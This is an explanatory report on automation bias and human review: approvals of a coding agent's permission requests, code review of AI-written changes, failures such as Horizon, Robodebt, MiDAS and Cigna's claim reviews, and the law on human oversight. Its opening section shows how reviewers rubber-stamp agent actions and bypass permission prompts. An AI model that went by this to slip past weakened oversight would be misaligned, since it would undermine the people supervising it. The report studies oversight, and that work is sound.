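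### Approving an AI agent's actions

People who supervise AI agents have many actions to review, few of which are wrong. An agent is software that carries out a task by taking a series of actions itself, such as editing files and running commands. Some agents ask for permission before each risky action, so their users review dozens or hundreds of requests a day.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission requests but reject 39 per cent of its plans for whole tasks. Anthropic, which makes the agent, takes the difference as a sign that many users approve individual actions by reflex.

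The 97 per cent approval rate alone cannot show this because, as with any low override rate, few requests may have needed refusing. The rate for plans does not prove that users read plans more carefully either, because a plan offers more to disagree with, and a user may reject a safe one because she wants something different. The approval rate also leaves out decisions that users no longer make. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have at some point bypassed permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests bypassed.

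Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

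That is a very low detection rate for an error meant to be obvious, though the conditions may have lowered it. The testers worked in an artificial environment where none of their own files were at risk. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and may have concentrated on finishing the coding task. No group judged the same commands outside a coding session, so it is unclear whether the testers who missed the error didn't read the command or read it and failed to see the danger.

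Fatigue or habit may well explain the fall from 17 to 5 per cent, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who got through more than 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the comparison, because it was announcing that an automated check would replace most permission requests by default. The evidence would be much stronger if independent researchers repeated the test with programmers working on their own projects.

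Experienced users may be shifting from approving each action to watching the agent and interrupting it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic analysis in which experienced users let the agent act without approval more often but also interrupted it more often. Supervising this way spares them hundreds of nearly identical approval requests, but a user who isn't watching when the agent deletes the wrong files can only find out afterwards.

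### Reviewing code that software wrote

Programmers also review an agent's finished work. In most software companies, a programmer submits each change as a pull request, and a colleague examines it before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of changes completed per engineer. By April 2026, about 90 per cent of changes were labelled as written by AI.

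| | Earlier | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| People acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Changes with any human review, per cent | 89 | 68 |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer, per cent | 39 | 21 |
| Changes with an automated review, per cent | 19 | 84 |

Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to review, and the median change grew from 35 to 61 lines. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. On these figures, about nine times as many changes went without human review by April 2026 as before.

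An approval without comment may be careless, or the reviewer may have read the code and found nothing wrong. Automated reviewers could have dealt with the small points that people used to comment on. He and colleagues looked for signs of harm and found none. The share of changes that programmers later had to undo stayed flat or fell slightly, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. They interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence that the lost human review did not matter, because a flaw can stay in the code for years before anyone notices it, and programmers usually repair a faulty change without undoing it.

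The fall in human review may also depend on who submits the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research and development projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. About 80 per cent of changes without signs of AI use had a formal review by another person, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. This suggests that much of the gap comes from a small number of prolific contributors whose changes are reviewed less often, and that people do not generally approve AI-written code without review.

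Adding an automated reviewer does not necessarily make human reviewers' work easier. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 programmers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Those who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume. Asked how their work had changed, 71 per cent said they now paid more attention to larger questions, such as the design and purpose of a code change, and 14 per cent disagreed. This could be a good use of people's time if software handles the details reliably. However, *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which reviewers with AI help found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones.

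Reviewing may also be teaching programmers less than it did. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, half of the respondents said that code review had become less valuable for learning new ways to write code, while 28 per cent disagreed. These are opinions from one company, and fewer than one in ten of the people invited took part. The remedies they rated most helpful included making authors do more of the checking before they submit a change. Authors who correct the AI's work themselves regain some of the lost practice and leave fewer bad changes for reviewers to find.

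## What happened when review failed, or worked, in real institutions?

In most experiments on automation bias, reviewers have the evidence they need and the power to reject a wrong output. Reviewers in real institutions sometimes lack one or both. In some of the best-known failures, people noticed that the software was wrong but could not stop it. In others, the institution had arranged the work so that nobody checked the software's output.

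### Horizon's false shortfalls

In about September 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in branches across the United Kingdom. Bugs sometimes made Horizon show a loss in a branch's accounts when no money was missing. The Post Office then held the postmaster who ran the branch responsible for the shortfall.

Two checks could have exposed such errors. Post Office staff could have checked whether the money was really missing before demanding it. When a postmaster was charged with theft, false accounting or fraud, a court had to decide whether the loss was real. In England and Wales, the Post Office brought these prosecutions itself until 2013. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry, the prosecutors asserted or implied in each case that Horizon's data was wholly reliable.

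Some Fujitsu employees knew that Horizon could be wrong before the first branch received it. Williams found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, also knew or should have known this. Postmasters complained almost from the start, and members of Parliament later took up their case. The Post Office still maintained what Williams calls "the fiction that its data was always accurate".

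Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office wrongly held many thousands liable for losses. Some victims went to prison, became bankrupt or fell seriously ill, and Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* reports that some took their own lives. Williams estimates that courts acquitted only about 7.5 per cent of those prosecuted. A trial should be a very thorough form of human review, but in these trials the prosecutor vouched for the software.

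In 2019, a High Court judge accepted the main arguments of about 555 claimants who had sued the Post Office. Their campaign gained momentum after a television drama about it. By 30 September 2026, the compensation schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 people, an average of roughly £120,000 each, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Some of these people had lost tens of pounds, while others had been imprisoned. When Williams wrote his *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026) in July, he had yet to publish the rest of his report, including the evidence about who knew of the faults.

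### Robodebt's averaged incomes

In 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, that used software to look for past overpayments to people on welfare. The software divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with the income she had declared each fortnight, as Information Age's *Crude and cruel* describes. If the average was higher than the declared figure, the software raised a debt.

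The calculation is wrong for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then studies for the other half, earning nothing and claiming a benefit. Her yearly income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights when she truthfully declared no earnings, or A$6,500 in total. If every extra dollar of income reduces the benefit by 50 cents, she appears to owe A$3,250. An expert who reported to the later royal commission makes the same point about students in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, and adds that the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

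To find the mistake, the department needed to know what the student earned in each fortnight, and it largely left her to establish that. Joel Townsend, the director of Monash Law Clinics, says in LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* that the scheme in effect made recipients responsible for proving whether a debt existed. The scheme covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, so some people would have needed records at least five years old.

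Recipients could also appeal to a tribunal, and there human review worked. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunal members rejected income averaging in numerous decisions. But the department kept applying it to everyone else until November 2019, although APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) dates heavy public criticism to the end of 2016. An appeal corrects one output, but if the institution doesn't then change the rule that produced it, the next person receives the same wrong output and has to appeal too.

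Some 526,000 people received debt notices under Australia's Robodebt scheme. To pay, some took out loans, used credit cards or drained their retirement savings. Mothers told the royal commission, led by Catherine Holmes, about children who had died by suicide after receiving notices. The commission found that the scheme's use of income averaging did not produce accurate results. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

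### MiDAS, and what the 93 per cent covers

Michigan had already made much the same mistake with wages. In late 2013, its Unemployment Insurance Agency launched MiDAS, a $47 million system to detect fraudulent unemployment claims. The agency often averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $650 a week for six weeks, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven, would appear to have earned $300 every week, including the weeks when she had truthfully declared no wages.

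MiDAS could issue a finding of fraud without anyone checking it first. FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016) reports that a state document described the software as designed to work without human intervention. The software also often lacked information. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records, obtained by the Detroit Free Press, that show a serious fault in importing data. The agency stopped issuing automatic findings in August 2015 and gave the decisions to trained staff.

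Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The widely quoted error rate of 93 per cent comes from a state review of some of those cases, and the Associated Press (2017) specifies that the computer had decided the ones reviewed. If the rate had applied to all 53,633, nearly 50,000 findings would have been wrong. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused, which would be about 75 per cent.

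A later review found a lower rate. The agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it had re-examined 14,454 of 28,000 cases and reversed 6,872, or 47.5 per cent. In 72 per cent of the reversals, the original finding had relied on averaged wages, a practice that the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed such a finding unless an employer supplied the wages for each week. Some people whose findings were reversed may therefore have committed fraud, but the agency could not prove it, and it needed that proof before it accused them.

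The Associated Press's wording suggests the later review included cases staff had handled. If so, nearly half of the findings failed that review even though a person had been involved. Staff who use the same averaged wages as the software will repeat its mistakes, however carefully they work.

People lost their benefits and faced demands for repayment. Michigan's unemployment agency announced refunds of more than $20.8 million (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). A $20 million settlement followed, and according to the Ford School, the victims had by then waited nearly nine years.

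### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna, a large American health insurer, kept doctors in its claim review system, PXDX, which ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on in 2023. Cigna says PXDX automatically approves certain claims that have the correct diagnosis codes. The journalists reported that it also let Cigna's doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Public Citizen's *Pro Publica reports that health insurer Cigna doctors denied 300,000 claims* quotes the finding that doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

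At an average of 1.2 seconds per denial, the doctors could have reviewed few claims carefully. The 300,000 denials add up to 100 hours, which is enough time for five-minute checks of at most 1,200 claims, or 0.4 per cent of the total.

The figures show that the doctors' approval gave patients almost no protection if the software had made a mistake. They do not show how many of the denials were wrong, and many may have been correct under the patients' policies. The speed was a result of how the system was designed, not of a few doctors rushing. A former Cigna official who helped to devise the system told ProPublica that his team thought it "might fall into a legal gray zone", and that the company's lawyers approved it.

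Patients whose claims the doctors rejected could receive unexpected bills. They could appeal, but few Americans do. PBS cites federal data showing that insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2 per cent of them, or around 98,000. If one in ten of those denials had been wrong, there would have been 4.9 million wrong denials, and appeals would have reached at most 2 per cent of them.

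Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. In 2023, two of its members sued in a federal court in California. The Hospitalist reports that they allege Cigna broke state rules by failing to review claims thoroughly, fairly and objectively. The 1.2-second figure comes from company records that journalists examined, not from a court's findings.

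### Invented citations in court

Language models sometimes cite cases that do not exist or invent quotations from real ones. The lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for removing these errors. She can usually check a citation in a few minutes by looking up the case, and unlike Cigna's doctors, she has time to do so.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first prominent American example, two lawyers relied on cases that ChatGPT had invented. In June 2023, a New York court imposed a $5,000 penalty. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, quotes the court's finding of bad faith, based on "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court". Conscious avoidance and weak automation bias both involve failing to check, but only in conscious avoidance does the person suspect that something is wrong.

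The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on false material from AI, along with a few unconfirmed cases. The database had about 712 entries at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). In Britain, Lee had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October 2026 (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

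The problem may have peaked. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had found 117 in the fourth quarter, though some recent cases may not have reached him yet. He attributes the fall mainly to better AI models and tools. If he is right, the fall is not evidence that lawyers are checking more carefully.

Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. Vaquill AI counted 1,492 American entries in October 2026, with 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Someone without a lawyer has no trained reviewer, so those 885 entries are not failures of professional review. But entries involving lawyers still rose, from 207 in 2025 to 361 in a little over nine months of 2026.

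Lawyers still need to check the output of software made for them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites tests, published in 2025, in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering gave false information 17 to 33 per cent of the time. Those rates have probably fallen since, but in April 2026 an American appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal publishers. The case involved errors from a lawyer who admitted using CoCounsel, a product for lawyers.

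Courts have struck out briefs and ordered lawyers to pay costs. Among the American entries in Charlotin's list that involve a lawyer and record a payment above $1, the median is $3,000 and the largest is more than $110,000. Several courts said they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had promptly admitted the mistake. Charlotin also lists a judge, along with a prosecutor, as a user of AI in a Georgia case with fabricated and misrepresented authorities. The state's supreme court set aside the trial court's order and sent the case back. In Quebec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that did not exist.

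The database includes only cases in which somebody eventually caught the problem. An opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look up each case in a brief, because an invented one damages her opponent, so unlike the insurance clerk, she needs no bonus to make rare errors worth finding. Nobody knows how many invented citations get past both sides and the judge, so nobody can calculate a miss rate from the database. Charlotin told Robert that he does not think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

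### What Petrov knew

Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, is the usual example of a person who was right to overrule a machine. On 26 September 1983, he was on duty at a command centre near Moscow that monitored satellites for signs of an American nuclear attack. The computers reported the launch of one missile, then four more. His job was to alert his superiors. Tensions were high because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board earlier that month. According to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the man who saved the world, dies at 77* (2017), he stared for a few seconds at a screen showing the word "launch". He then correctly judged that the warning was false.

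Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives three reasons for Petrov's judgement that the alarm was false. The main one, by his later account, was that the United States would have begun a nuclear war with a barrage of missiles, not five. He also doubted the satellite technology, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual. The radar would only have picked up incoming missiles some minutes after launch, so the lack of a detection was weaker evidence at first than it was later.

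The satellite system reported launches but had no information about how a country would start a nuclear war. Petrov did, and it greatly changed what the warning meant. To take invented numbers, suppose he had at first thought an attack and a malfunction equally likely. If only one real attack in 50 would begin with so few missiles, but half of all malfunctions would show so few, the number of missiles alone divides the odds of an attack by 25. The chance of an attack falls from 50 per cent to about 4 per cent. Someone with relevant knowledge can therefore sensibly reject an alarm without knowing what caused it.

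*The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) describes the decision as intuition, as people often do. He later gave better reasons than intuition, although he had had years to put them into words. Unlike many reviewers, he also had independent evidence, a single alarm to consider, and an obvious reason to fear a mistake. Nobody can be sure that he prevented a war, because his superiors would still have had to act on his report before any missile was launched.

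Petrov's one correct override is weak evidence for human review in general. If the United States had begun with a small attack, the same reasoning would have delayed a true warning. The case shows what a reviewer needs in order to do better than a system, but not how often officers in his position would have judged correctly. The decision also did not help his career, as the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* indicates by contrasting the result for humanity with the result for him. Officers who know that a correct override may go unrewarded have less reason to attempt one.

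### Would a more careful reviewer have helped?

One way to sort these failures is to ask whether the harm would still have happened if the people involved had never deferred to a machine without good reason. If it would have, automation bias was not the main cause.

| Case | What such a reviewer could have changed | Main cause | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Little, since postmasters had already reported the faults | The Post Office defended the system | Independent investigators and prosecutors, and disclosure of known faults |
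| Robodebt | One debt at a time, as tribunal members did | The department left recipients to disprove debts and kept using a faulty rule | Proof of each debt before a demand, and a review of the rule after lost appeals |
| MiDAS | Nothing, because no reviewer had the job | The agency had removed the reviewer | A person who decides, using weekly wage records |
| Cigna, on ProPublica's account | Very little in 1.2 seconds without the file | The company left doctors no real review to do | Time to read the file, and a limit on cases per doctor |
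| Invented citations by lawyers | Nearly all of them | Lawyers trusted the output or did not look | Looking up every citation before filing |

Of these cases, only the lawyers' citations fit automation bias well, and some of those lawyers may have suspected a problem and filed anyway. The remedies for automation bias would have done little in the other cases. A course on the limits of software would not have given Cigna's doctors more time, and a second opinion would not have helped a postmaster if the Post Office had ignored that too.

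Many of the jurors and magistrates who believed Horizon's figures were misinformed, so they are poor examples of automation bias. They often had little evidence against the system, because the organisation best placed to disclose its faults was vouching for it.

The causes can also overlap. Williams's finding that Post Office employees "knew or should have known" covers two groups. Employees who knew about the faults and denied them were defending the institution, while those who should have known may have trusted the computer more than the postmasters, which is automation bias. That trust could have helped the denial last, because colleagues who believed in Horizon would have had no reason to question those who denied the faults. The remaining volumes may show how many people belonged to each group.

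Money probably mattered too. False shortfalls, debts and fraud findings gave institutions grounds to collect payments, and wrongly rejecting a claim saved an insurer the cost of treatment. The Ford School lists raising revenue among the aims of MiDAS. In the earlier model, a missed error left the reviewer worse off, but these institutions could gain from one at first, and the refunds and compensation came years later. This doesn't prove that anyone wanted the errors, but it suggests that an institution that can gain from its software's errors should not be the only judge of whether the software works.

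An outside check need not be expensive when the error rate is very high. If a proper review would overturn 47.5 per cent of Michigan's fraud findings, the chance that it would uphold all of 20 findings picked at random is about one in 400,000. An auditor could have exposed the problem in a few days, before the agency had issued tens of thousands of findings. But she would have needed each person's actual wages for each week, because the averaged figures would have made the wrong findings look correct to her too.

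## What does the law require of human review?

Cigna's doctors formally made each denial, even if they spent about a second on it. Some legal protections apply only when software decides alone, so it can matter a great deal whether such a denial counts as a human decision. A company could avoid those protections by paying someone to click a button, so courts and legislators have had to work out how much a reviewer must do.

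### When a score is already a decision

In the EU, the main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

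The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2023 judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as SCHUFA. The Court treated Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition, which a company can break even if nobody complains. The prohibition has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

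Article 22 does not apply if a person really makes the decision. If software lawfully makes it alone, the customer can ask for a person to review it afterwards.

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman the Court calls OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

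A German court had found that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the applicant's score is insufficient. On that basis, the CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under any other reading, SCHUFA, which calculated the score, would not have had to explain the logic behind it because it had made no decision, and the bank could not have explained it because lenders generally don't know how the score is calculated.

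The judgment sets no percentage for "strongly". As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the outcome depended on a factual finding about how lenders use the score, so another score could fall outside Article 22 if lenders gave it less weight.

How often lenders follow a score is an imperfect guide to its influence. Suppose two banks each refuse 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. At the first, staff would have refused 90 of them based on their payslips and debts alone, so the score changed about five outcomes. At the second, staff would have refused only 40, so the score changed about 55. Only the second bank depends heavily on the score, though both follow it equally often. To show that it resembles the first bank, a lender would need to measure how often its staff refuse such applicants without seeing the score.

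The Court's argument about a gap in protection also fits less well when one company both produces and uses the score. SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, whereas an insurer that runs its own fraud software can explain the score itself. But the Court read "decision" broadly, and the same reasoning could apply to a clerk who refuses nearly every claim with a score above 80. On the day of the judgment, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, the city's data protection commissioner compared AI systems that prepare decisions with credit agencies.

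Article 22 may soon change. One proposal would redefine when an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, an interview by Vorniceanu (2026), Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights objects that a company could then justify automated decisions simply because it had designed its service to depend on them. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that member states have agreed a negotiating position on the wider reform. Talks with the European Parliament have not begun, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

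### What the AI Act expects a reviewer to be able to do

The GDPR says little about what makes a reviewer competent. The EU's AI Act is more detailed, but only for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in employment, education and credit assessment. The insurer's software for kitchen claims would probably not count as high-risk, because the Act's entry on insurance covers pricing and risk assessment for life and health policies.

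The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the rule on human oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people doing so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
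- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or bring the system safely to a halt.

Article 14 describes automation bias as the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. This is broader than most psychological definitions because it covers automatic reliance even when the output is right and nothing contradicts it. It makes sense for a safety rule to cover that habit, because a reviewer who has it will not check the output when it is wrong.

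A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. A second reviewer helps most if the two make different mistakes. If each accepts 40 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 16 per cent. If they both mistake the same close lookalikes for matches, the figure could be close to 40 per cent.

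The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception may remove the second check where a mistake would do the most harm.

None of these duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review, the AI Omnibus, the EU's first substantive amendment to the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before many of the high-risk rules were due to start. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

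### Who must prevent automation bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine what the awareness duty would mean in practice. Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the AI Act names, and as far as they know, no earlier EU law explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias. The Act's drafting history hardly explains the choice. The European Parliament had referred to experiments in which people trusted AI more than their own judgement, but the final text does not discuss the research.

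Their main criticism is that the explicit duty falls on the provider, although the deployer causes much of the over-reliance. A provider controls the screen and the instructions, but not how many cases a bank gives each loan officer, how tired she is or whether her manager questions every override. Even with an excellent screen, reviewers could approve everything because the bank allows them 20 seconds a case.

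Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read it together with Article 14. Deployers would then have to address the causes of automation bias that they control. This reading is sensible because Article 14 would achieve little if it required nothing beyond the provider's manual, but no court has yet had to decide the point.

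Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that providers may treat the duty as only a duty to notify. A line on the screen saying that people tend to over-rely on AI would be cheap and easy to document, but the experiments by Vicente and Matute give little reason to expect it to help much. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that the law should require measures that reduce the bias, since Article 14 says oversight must be effective.

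Because the Act refers to over-reliance but not under-reliance, a provider that takes the duty seriously has an incentive to make reviewers override the software too often, perhaps by displaying doubts about good outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislators may have accepted some extra human error in order to keep decisions in human hands. But that error would harm people such as a borrower whose loan a reviewer refused after the software had correctly approved it.

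### Proving that a reviewer was biased

If a loan officer refuses a good applicant after seeing a wrong score, a regulator would struggle to show that automation bias was the reason. Awareness is a state of mind, so one refusal is little evidence of whether the officer was aware of the bias. An experiment could test the bank's whole review process, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect it would usually cost too much.

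They think expert testimony is the most practical evidence for now. A psychologist could look at the reviewer's training, the design of the screen and the time she spent on each case, and could show that these conditions made careful review unlikely or impossible. Such testimony is less useful against a bank that gives its staff ten minutes a case, because a long review is weak evidence of whether the reviewer was careful.

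Sometimes there is no agreed right answer. In one example from the research literature, a provider says that its hiring software should select women at no less than 80 per cent of the rate for men. The software picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interview, which is 75 per cent. The result is unfair by the provider's standard, but the employer may still judge that the process was fair. With so few applicants, inviting one more woman would have closed the gap. EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on fixed ratios, so the reviewer is not bound by the provider's figure. If she accepts the shortlist, it is very hard to prove that she was biased towards the software.

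Testing a whole oversight process raises similar problems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) observes that it is still difficult to define when oversight is effective, or when a person sufficiently understands a system's limits. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards that will accompany the AI Act refer to the current state of research. The standards could include a checklist of known causes of over-reliance and their remedies, which experts would keep up to date. A checklist would be easier to enforce than a requirement about a reviewer's state of mind, but a company could complete every item and still have reviewers who miss most errors.

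The Act's awareness duty may also not cover some systems that cause automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a provider can classify a system in a listed field as not high-risk under certain conditions, for example if it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The provider makes this judgement itself before the product goes on sale. If the provider wrongly assumes that software which only supports a decision cannot influence that decision, the awareness duty never applies. This gap is limited because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people, which most credit and hiring scores do.

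Complying with the AI Act would not settle whether a decision is automated under the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that even if a bank trained its staff, warned them about automation bias and gave them full authority to override the score, its decisions could still count as automated under the SCHUFA judgment if staff based nearly every refusal on that score. The AI Act mainly concerns whether the reviewer is equipped to disagree, while Article 22 of the GDPR concerns what determines the outcome.

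### Britain, California and Arizona

Britain used to have the same Article 22 as the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with rules that generally allow companies to let software make significant decisions alone. Companies must tell the person affected about the decision and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

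Under the British Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. A clerk's signature is not enough by itself, but the Act does not specify how long a reviewer must spend on a case or how often they should disagree with the automated result. Failing the test matters less in Britain than in the EU, because a British company that fails it usually has to provide safeguards for its customers rather than face a general ban.

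California's privacy regulations are more specific. They apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making about matters such as lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise the business must generally give people notice and a chance to opt out. In some cases it can offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead.

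In September 2026, California also adopted a ban on firing decisions made by AI alone. New statutes there normally take effect on the following 1 January unless they set another date. Such a ban raises the SCHUFA problem again, because a manager who approves every dismissal the software recommends has technically taken part in each decision.

Under Arizona's HB 2175, a medical director must individually review a claim or request for treatment before a health insurer denies it on grounds of medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source, which would include software. Insurers may still approve claims automatically. This distinction is reasonable because a patient loses nothing when software wrongly approves her treatment, and doctors can spend their time on denials.

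| Rule | What a person must do | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Make a decision that does not draw strongly on an automated score | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Be able to understand, question, override and stop the system | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Have meaningful involvement in the decision | In force since February 2026 |
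| California privacy regulations | Interpret the output, analyse it with other information and have power to change the decision | In force, with compliance on automated decisions due by 1 January 2027 |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Review each medical denial and use independent judgement | In force since July 2026 |

A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a denial would almost certainly fail the Arizona test, but it would be much harder to catch one who reads the file for five minutes and then follows the software against her own opinion. The record would show an individual review, and only she would know that her judgement had not been independent.

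### Does a duty to review make bad software acceptable?

Ben Green, who researches technology and government, thinks rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that they rest on the mistaken belief that reviewers can reliably tell good outputs from bad ones. In his view, requiring human review therefore gives officials false confidence, so governments adopt software they should have rejected, and its developers escape responsibility for its faults.

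For example, suppose a council would never buy benefits software that gets 10 per cent of cases wrong. The supplier adds a reviewer, and the council assumes that she will catch nine errors in ten, leaving only 1 per cent of decisions wrong. If she actually catches four in ten and overturns no correct decisions, 6 per cent are wrong. The council has then bought a system it would have refused had it known how few errors she would catch.

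The argument depends on what the council would have done without the rule. If it would have bought the software anyway and let it decide alone, the reviewer has reduced the error rate from 10 per cent to 6. If the council's staff used to get 8 per cent of cases wrong, the software with a reviewer is still an improvement, despite its flaws. Green's objection is strongest when an institution buys the software because it has been promised human review.

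The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists common assumptions about oversight that often turn out to be wrong. They include the beliefs that a person's presence means the decision is not automated, that the person has real authority to disagree, and that review can make up for a defective system.

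One of its examples is a Polish system that sorted unemployed people into three categories between 2014 and 2019 and gave each category different support. Job centre advisers could override the classification, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override it. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. The advisers formally had the power that Article 14 requires, but many could not use it.

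In another of its examples, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, and better awareness of automation bias would not have given it that power.

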